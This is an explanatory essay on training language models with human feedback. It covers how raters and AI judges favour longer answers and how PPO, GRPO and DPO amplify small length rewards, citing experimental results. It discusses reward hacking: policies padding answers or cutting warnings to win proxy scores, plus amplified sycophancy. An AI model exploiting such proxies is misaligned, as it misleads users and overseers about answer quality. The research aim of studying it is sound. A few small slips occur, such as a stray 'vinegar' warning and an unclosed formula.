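# Training language models to answer concisely with human feedback, and the risk of trading one proxy for another

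## How preference feedback trains a model, and what concision means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would choose, and training then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) says the method became famous through the release of ChatGPT. A well-known side effect is that models often give longer answers after this training. Developers have tried many corrections, but these can create new problems, such as teaching a model to shorten its answers by cutting doubts and warnings.

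Suppose someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. One model answers in 88 words:

"Great question! Mould is a very common problem in bathrooms, because mould thrives in warm, damp places. Fortunately, there are effective ways to deal with it. One popular option is bleach. Spray the tiles with diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, then scrub and rinse. While you do this, it is important to keep a window open for ventilation, and you should never mix bleach with another cleaner, because the mixture can give off poisonous gas. By following these simple steps, you can enjoy a clean, fresh, mould-free bathroom!"

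Another model answers in 31:

"Spray the tiles with diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, then scrub and rinse. Keep a window open. Never mix bleach with another cleaner, because the mixture can give off poisonous gas."

Both answers give the same instructions and warnings. The longer answer's 57 extra words, except perhaps the remark about damp, don't help someone who wants clean tiles. For training to favour the 31-word answer, the training signal has to reflect both that the extra words don't help and that the 31 words leave out nothing the reader needs. A word count measures neither. The first sentence alone, at 13 words, would win on a count, but it leaves out the warning about vinegar, so its reader might use some next.

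### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built from GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes a first stage in which contractors write good answers to prompts and the model trains to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. According to Lambert, it took about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT.

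Next, the fine-tuned model generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and a contractor marks which is best. Much of the method's appeal is that people find this easier than writing an excellent answer themselves. The resulting record holds the prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but usually no reason for the choice. A contractor who picks the 88-word answer because it is friendly and one who picks it because it seems thorough therefore produce the same record.

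OpenAI selected the contractors with a screening test, gave them written instructions, and cautioned that the result might not match the preferences of any broader group. The contractors were also paid to read answers, whereas a user might be reading one while trying to clean a bathroom. Raters often favour longer answers.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a small layer that outputs a score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ given prompt $x$:

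$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ is short for $r(x,y_1)$, the score of the first answer, and $r_2$ is the score of the second. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

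The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the result, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that one score per answer can account for everyone's choices, so it cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive.

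### Optimising the policy

In the last stage the reward model replaces the contractors. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model as it stood before preference training, normally the output of supervised fine-tuning. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, training seeks the policy that maximises

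$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers, so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts probability on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

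This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now multiply the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divide by whatever constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise becomes the divergence between $\pi$ and this new distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which no choice of policy can affect. A divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

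$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy under RLHF is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.2 higher, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer about 7.4 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 55 times as often when $\beta = 0.05$. These ratios are the same whether the extra 0.2 comes from a better explanation or from an opener like "Great question!"

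Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Practical methods approximate it, or a similar result, in different ways.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples answers from the model being trained and scores them. A separate value network predicts at each token how the answer will score. PPO makes a token more probable if the result that follows is better than predicted, and less probable if it is worse. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction, which keeps one batch of answers from changing the model too much.

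Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) omits the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, computed over the group's rewards. When each answer gets a single score, all its tokens get the same advantage. If the padded answer about the tiles scores above its group's average, the update reinforces both its opening pleasantry and its warning about gas.

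Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

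Each update raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, most strongly for pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Lambert reports that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, though developers still use them widely because they are simple.

Best-of-N does not train the policy. The policy produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This takes more computation per question, and a larger N gives the reward model's scoring more influence over what the user reads.

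### Length, verbosity, concision and elegance

An answer's length is usually counted in tokens. An answer is verbose if a writer could remove words without losing anything the reader needs. It is concise if it gives the reader everything they need in few words, and elegant if its structure and wording make a sound idea easy to grasp. Only length can be measured from the text without knowing what the reader wanted.

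The 13-word answer about the tiles is therefore short but not concise, because it omits a warning the reader needs. An answer can also be both long and concise. A student who asks for a full proof of a theorem may get two pages because the proof needs every line, and cutting them to a paragraph would leave only a sketch.

Some published definitions of concision do not account for the missing warning. *ConCISE* (2025), which proposes an automatic measure of concision, defines it as using the fewest words without sacrificing accuracy. The 13-word answer is accurate even though it omits the warning. The measure compresses an answer in several ways and uses a language model to check whether the meaning survives, so it takes the original answer as its standard. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) objects to this choice and argues for judging concision against the least that would suffice for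 the task, distinguishing questions that call for brevity from those that call for explanation. The objection is a good one, because if the original answer lacks the warning, a faithful compression will lack it too, and comparing the two cannot reveal the omission. However, deciding what would suffice is harder because it requires a judgement about the reader.

Elegance is different from concision. If a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, "5,050" is the most concise answer for someone who only wants the total. Someone who wants to see why is better off with a longer reply that pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, making fifty pairs that each add up to 101. A third reply could add the hundred numbers one at a time and be just as correct, but few readers would understand more after reading it. A reward for brevity would always score the bare total highest.

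There is some evidence that readers judge concision and readability separately. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared language models' answers with accepted answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips. The evaluation flagged 69.1% of the models' answers as verbose, against 5.8% of the accepted ones. The models typically gave the core of the answer but added alternative solutions and background. Even so, their answers were judged more readable on 58.3% of questions, and the accepted answers on 35.1%. The extra material may not be what made the models' answers readable, since layout or plainer wording could explain the preference equally well. But simply cutting these answers down could remove something readers liked along with the redundancy. Requests to generate code drew the most verbose answers, while conceptual questions drew comparatively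 few.

### The proxy and the true reward

The true reward is what people want from an answer. No training method has access to it, so methods optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true reward. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true reward as $r^*(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, and call a proxy misspecified when it ranks answers differently from the true reward.

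They also define a proxy gap, $r^* - \tilde{r}$, but a large gap is not necessarily harmful. A proxy that scores every answer to a prompt two points too high leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the differences between scores stay the same. The harm comes from errors that differ between answers to the same prompt. If the reward model scores the 88-word answer half a point too high and the 31-word answer correctly, training pushes the model towards padding.

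Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start optimising for it. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. When Goodhart's law applies, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on both old and new prompts, while the quality people wanted stalls or declines.

Length is often a reasonable proxy for quality, which makes it awkward to deal with. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which documented that answers grew longer during PPO training, allows that length may be legitimate to optimise where longer answers are more informative. An answer that includes the warning about gas is longer and better than the same answer without it. Shortness is also a proxy. A fixed penalty per token, if set high enough, would make the 13-word answer score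 higher than the 31-word one, and the policy would learn to drop the warning.

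## Why raters and AI judges prefer longer answers

A rater who picks the longer of two answers is often right. The longer one may contain a fact the shorter one lacks, such as the warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners, or a step the reader needs in order to follow the reasoning. But a rater may also prefer a long answer because it looks like more work, is tedious to check, or sounds expert, none of which helps the person with the mould.

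Picking the longer answer can even be a sensible shortcut. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a rater who cannot tell which is better will be right 60% of the time by always picking the longer one, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. But a reward model trained on these choices may learn to reward length itself, and a policy can then write longer answers without the extra information that used to come with length.

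### Human raters

OpenAI's researchers encountered this problem before InstructGPT. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts using people's comparisons of summaries. They expected length to affect the ratings, so they kept only posts whose original summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. Even so, the models learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the largest model's summaries to the posters' own, but controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between this model and one trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

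Not all of that third is bias, because controlling for length removes some real quality along with any preference for length itself. The raters were judging how well a summary conveyed the post to someone who would never read it, and under such a tight limit a few more tokens can convey noticeably more. The model improved on every dimension the raters scored, particularly coverage of the post's important content.

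A smaller test in the same work comes closer to isolating the bias. Raters made minimal edits to improve summaries, and a separate group then compared the versions. That group preferred the edited summary 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made it shorter. The largest policy's reward model preferred the edited summary nearly as often overall, at 82.8%, but only 62.6% of the time when the edit had made it shorter. Shortening edits may simply be subtler improvements, which would explain why people preferred them less often, but not why the reward model's rate fell so much further. The reward model seems to have learned a stronger preference for length than the raters had.

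Even careful people favour longer answers, partly because long explanations are convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, with the model's answer and an explanation. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

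People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones. The data were 25 times more probable if length affected confidence than if it did not. Yet the extra words did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, they put more confidence in the correct answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word statements, where guessing would give 50%. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and an expert might well notice when a long explanation is wrong. The experiment also measured confidence, not preference, though a rater looking for the more helpful answer has an obvious reason to pick the one they believe.

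*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what ratings leave out. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because raters didn't notice them. Raters agreed with one another far more about refusals than about factual errors, which take work to find.

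A second experiment suggests that raters often miss factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues had models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. They asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and checked some of the answers themselves. In assertive answers, the crowdworkers found factual errors 2.2% of the time, while the researchers found them 24.6% of the time. In cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%.

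Raters also missed repetition, the plainest form of verbosity, in the same answers. Crowdworkers reported it in 1.2% of the assertive answers, and the researchers in 10.5%. An assertive tone may well hide padding as well as mistakes, but these comparisons rest on only about sixty expert-checked answers per tone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so the effects of tone and length can't be fully separated.

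But people prefer longer answers only up to a point. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. None of these experiments isolates the effect of apparent effort, which would require comparing two answers that differ only in how much work they seem to have taken.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person, mostly because it is cheaper. In 2023, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the price of a comparison at about five cents for GPT-4 and about 75 cents for a person. But Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on a judge's verdicts inherits the judge's weaknesses. Early judges were bad at recognizing padding.

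*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a test of whether AI judges prefer padded answers. The researchers took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original, so the list's content appeared twice. According to Saito and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

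That made GPT-4 look nearly immune, but duplicated lists are easy to spot. Saito and colleagues therefore used ordinary conversations on which people had already recorded a preference. People tended to favour the longer reply, and GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did. When people had chosen the shorter reply, GPT-4 often chose the longer one anyway. The researchers turned this into a measure:

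$$\text{verbosity bias} = P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose longer})$$

GPT-4 was 32.8 percentage points more likely to disagree with people when they had preferred the shorter reply than when they had preferred the longer one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 points.

The measure can miss a bias toward length, because it takes human choices as the standard and a judge that copies people's own bias scores zero. It can also give an unbiased judge a positive score. Suppose the longer reply is better in 60% of pairs and people pick the worse reply a quarter of the time, regardless of length. A perfect judge would then disagree with 33% of their choices of the shorter reply and 18% of their choices of the longer, for a score of 0.15. Human error could therefore account for some of GPT-4's 0.328, though probably not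 all of it.

More recent judges differ in how much they prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
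|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other broke off early. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were not simply choosing the shorter text. The two negative scores are weak evidence because, with only 50 expanded pairs, they reflect net differences of six and two pairs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later judges may behave differently.

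Soumik treats a tie as the correct verdict when a judge compares an answer with its expanded version. This assumes that the reader's time doesn't matter. If the expansion adds nothing, most people would rather read the shorter answer, so a judge that slightly favors it may be more accurate than one that always calls a tie.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points, it favoured the formatted version by 0.76, nearly twice its preference for expansion. Two people who judged a sample of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. Long chatbot answers are often heavily formatted, so some of the apparent preference for length in everyday comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

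Models that judge spoken answers also prefer longer ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) gave such models pairs of recordings that had ended in a tie, and every model significantly favoured the longer recording. This hardly changed how the models ranked competing systems, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias did not favour any particular system. The bias probably matters more in training, which compares answers from a single policy. Many of those answers will be close in quality, and in close cases a small preference for length can decide the result.

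### Length and information

Judges might favour long answers for their length or for what the length contains. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue for the second explanation. They split the quality that an annotator $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

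$D$ is desirability, the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and by definition not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the answer's words are given the instruction.

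One experiment pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length without adding information. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the single copy more often than not. When it compared its ordinary answers with ones it had been prompted to make detailed or brief, it preferred the detailed answers 65.8% of the time and the brief ones only 16.0%. People chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the brief ones 10.8%. Extra length therefore helped when it added material, but not when it only repeated the answer. The brief answers may have lost for a good reason, since the prompt asked for only the most crucial points and some readers will have wanted the rest.

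One of the paper's examples casts doubt on its formula. A user asks whether a tweet that calls someone an idiot is offensive. One answer spends more than 500 words on context, tone and possible harm, and the other is much shorter. Both are civil and coherent, so their desirability should be about equal. The long answer has more information mass, so the formula predicts that it will win. GPT-4 preferred the long answer when used as a judge, but people preferred the short one.

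The formula can account for this only if the surplus discussion made the long answer less desirable. Hu and colleagues do count rambling, unrelated detail as a loss of desirability. But then desirability depends on length after all, at least when the extra length is material nobody needed, and those are the cases the theory has to explain.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, not how useful it is. In the answer about tiles, a paragraph on the history of bleach would raise the information mass, and so would the warning about gas, but only the warning would help someone cleaning tiles. The decomposition shows that judges respond to more than word count, but it cannot show which information an answer should have left out.

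### Questions that need longer answers

How much detail an answer should include depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, distinguish length-sensitive questions from length-neutral ones. People usually want more detail when they ask a length-sensitive question, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. They want a direct reply to a length-neutral one, such as what makes garlic spicy. The researchers also found that the link between length and human ratings varied between online forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice.

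An ordinary reward model agreed with human choices on 62.2% of pairs, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with length. Two existing corrections that ignore the difference between length-neutral and length-sensitive pairs lowered the correlation to −0.11 and −0.07, but also lowered agreement with human choices to 59.1% and 57.9%. They reduced the error rate on length-neutral pairs from 64% to below 40%, but raised it on length-sensitive pairs from 19% to about 45%.

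Those last figures are less informative than they look. Bu and colleagues sorted the test pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by reading the questions. If "length-sensitive" here means that people chose the longer answer, then any reward model with a weaker preference for length will do worse on those pairs and better on the others. The fall in overall agreement is more informative, but only if the human choices were good, because a reward model that stops copying raters' mistakes will also agree with them less.

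The trained policies provide some independent evidence. One correction produced answers less than half as long as those from the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4o preferred the uncorrected policy's answers 45% of the time and the shorter ones 25%, with the rest tied. The shorter answers had probably lost something useful, because Soumik found GPT-4o nearly indifferent to expansion, which makes a preference for padding an unlikely explanation. The other correction shortened answers much less, and the preferences were almost even, at 31% to 28%. Bu and colleagues propose a reward model that varies how much length counts depending on the question.

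All this makes zero correlation between reward and length a poor target, and a little algebra shows why. Write a reward model's score as $r = q + bL$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $L$ its length and $b$ the length bias, in points per extra word. Then

$$\text{Cov}(r, L) = \text{Cov}(q, L) + b\,\text{Var}(L)$$

If a reward model scores an answer as $q + bL$, where $q is the answer's quality and $L$ is its length in words, an unbiased model has $b = 0$. Its scores still rise with length if better answers tend to be longer. Removing the correlation between score and length requires $b = -\text{Cov}(q, L)/\text{Var}(L)$, which is negative in that case, so the model subtracts points for every word, useful or not.

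A correlation between score and length does not by itself show that a judge is biased. A perfect judge of the three answers about tiles might give the 13-word answer 0 because it omits the warning, the 31-word answer 3, and the 88-word answer 2 because of its padding. These scores are all correct, yet their correlation with length is 0.41. A correlation of zero can also hide a bad reward model. If a model scores padding too high on simple factual questions and detail too low on requests for explanation, the two errors could average out to a correlation of zero.

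In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) aim for rewards that don't depend on length when correctness stays the same, which is a better target than "global length neutrality". They apply it to school mathematics problems, where a researcher can lengthen a solution and check that it is still right. For practical advice like the answers about tiles, a fair test has to hold fixed everything the reader needs, as well as correctness.

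## How training turns a small reward for length into much longer answers

In three sets of preference data that Singhal and colleagues studied, annotators' preference for longer answers was modest, with the longer answer winning 56%, 60% and 63% of comparisons. Yet after PPO training on these data, the policies' answers were 130%, 27% and 59% longer. Newer models can show the same growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on one benchmark.

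Training magnifies the preference for length because it moves probability towards whatever scores highest, rather than imitating the raters' choices. It keeps doing so until the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

### The size of the shift

The best policy under RLHF multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that the lengths of the reference policy's answers to some prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Suppose also that the reward is $aL + q$, where $L$ is the length in tokens, $a$ is the reward per token, and $q$ covers everything else and is independent of length. The factor $e^{q/\beta}$ then has the same average effect at every length, so it drops out, and the lengths of the best policy's answers follow

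$$p^*(L) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(L-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{aL}{\beta}\right)$$

Completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(L-m)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{aL}{\beta} = -\frac{(L - m - as^2/\beta)^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is another normal distribution with the same variance, and its mean is higher by $as^2/\beta$.

If $a = 0.002$, $s = 50$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the average answer grows by $0.002 \times 2500 / 0.05 = 100$ tokens. The reward for length is small, since an answer 50 tokens longer than another scores only 0.1 higher, which in the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a rater choosing it 52.5% of the time. But after training, the average answer is longer than about 98% of the reference policy's answers.

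Doubling $\beta$ to 0.1 halves the shift to 50 tokens. Halving $s$ instead cuts it to 25, because when the reference policy's answers are all about the same length, there are few long ones for training to favour. The size of $a$ means little by itself, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

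The same reasoning works for traits other than length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but their result covers any measurable trait $g$. When $\beta$ is large, so that training pushes only gently, the average of $g$ changes by approximately

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(g, r)}{\beta}$$

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. Setting $g = L$ gives $as^2/\beta$ again if the rest of the reward is independent of length. If longer answers also tend to be better, the covariance is larger and answers grow further, this time for a good reason.

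Real answer lengths do not follow a normal distribution, and this can greatly affect how much answers grow. In the worked example, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{0.04}$, or about 1.04. Growth stops at 100 tokens because the tail of a normal distribution eventually falls faster than that. If a reference policy's long answers become rarer by less than 4% per token, the best policy keeps lengthening its answers until it reaches the token limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes the related point that a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. However, real training often stops well short of the optimum.

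A small reward for length has less effect on best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores. If $q$ in the example is also normal, with a standard deviation of one point, length has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score, and choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers adds about 7 tokens on average.

By the same formula, a negative $a$ makes answers shorter. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward was the score from a frozen critic, a network that judges answers. The uncorrected score favoured short answers, and the researchers applied four strengths of correction. From the weakest to the strongest, answer length changed by −35%, −4%, +13% and +34%. Length changed because the corrected score still depended on it, and the change did not itself make answers more likely to be correct.

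### How much of PPO's gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three datasets to measure how much of RLHF's apparent improvement was due to length. WebGPT holds 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, where upvotes decide the winner. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of chat replies written by a language model, which was told, for example, to be unhelpful when writing the losing reply.

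To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bucket before and after PPO. They called the weighted average of these differences the non-length reward gain:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\bar r_k^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average reward in bucket $k$, $n_k$ is the number of answers in it from both policies, and $n$ is the total number of answers. If PPO only replaces 100-token answers with typical 230-token ones, the reward rises but the NRG is zero.

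| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

NRG counts any gain that comes with extra length as a length gain, even when the extra text is useful, so the 2% for WebGPT does not mean that 98% of the gain was padding. One sample multiple-choice question asks which mixture a magnet can separate. Before PPO, the policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained why the other options were wrong. Another question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The policy first credited muscle memory in one sentence. After PPO, it added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded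 that it is mostly a matter of choice. NRG does not distinguish between these changes, although the first is a useful improvement and the second is mostly padding.

The comparison within length buckets is also less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, because few answers from before and after PPO had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer in length on WebGPT. The non-length shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack's higher share may be partly due to its token limit, because its answers were already long before training and had little room to grow.

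The normal model above also predicts these shares. Length contributes $a^2s^2/\beta$ to the reward gain and everything else contributes $\text{Var}(q)/\beta$, so length's share is the square of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward. The correlations for the three reward models were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, which gives predicted shares of 52%, 30% and 45%, but the measured shares were 98%, 47% and 73%. Length accounted for more of PPO's reward gain than the correlations predict, probably because a policy can learn to write longer answers far more easily than better ones. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about surface features in general.

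### A reward for length alone

The next experiment removed the learned reward model altogether. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{T} - 1\right|$$

The target $T$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The experiments also tested removing the KL penalty, and sampling eight answers from the starting policy and keeping the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting policy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

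| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward that did not depend on the question or the content of the answer performed about as well as one trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. With 500 test prompts per dataset, differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

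The evaluator that scored these wins combined twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI language models, and such evaluators can also be biased towards longer answers. On Stack, choosing the longest of eight answers won 57% of the time, so this bias could account for nearly all of ordinary PPO's advantage there.

Length alone can't account for the WebGPT results. The longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while length-only PPO won 56% with 118 tokens. Training on length must have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, which pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell without the penalty, which supports this, but choosing the longest of eight answers also stays close to the starting policy and brought no benefit. Another possible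 reason is that the length-only reward falls once an answer passes its target length, whereas choosing the longest of eight can select a rambling answer.

The experiment shows that a win rate of around 60% is poor evidence that a policy has learned anything subtle from its reward model. It does not show that people prefer longer answers merely for their length.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four ways to discourage longer answers during PPO: tripling the weight of the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards in each batch, leaving overlong answers out of the updates, and subtracting a length penalty from the reward. In every run that raised the reward, answers still ended up longer than at the start, and the reward ended up lower than with ordinary PPO. The length penalty raised the reward only on RLCD, where answers grew from 59 tokens to 72, and leaving out overlong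 answers raised it only on WebGPT.

However, some of the shorter answers were nearly as good. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the evaluator still chose the shorter answers over those from ordinary PPO 49% of the time.

According to the formula, tripling the KL weight should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, but on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. Short training runs and token limits may explain some of the mismatch. The formula is more accurate about length's share of the gain. A larger $\beta$ shrinks every shift by the same factor, so the share should stay about the same, and the researchers found that length continued to dominate across their changes to PPO.

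Changes to the reward model were more successful. One method discarded training pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as it lost. Another added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat a good answer to a different question, to teach the reward model relevance. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the within-prompt correlation between its scores and answer length.

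| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented with mismatched answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

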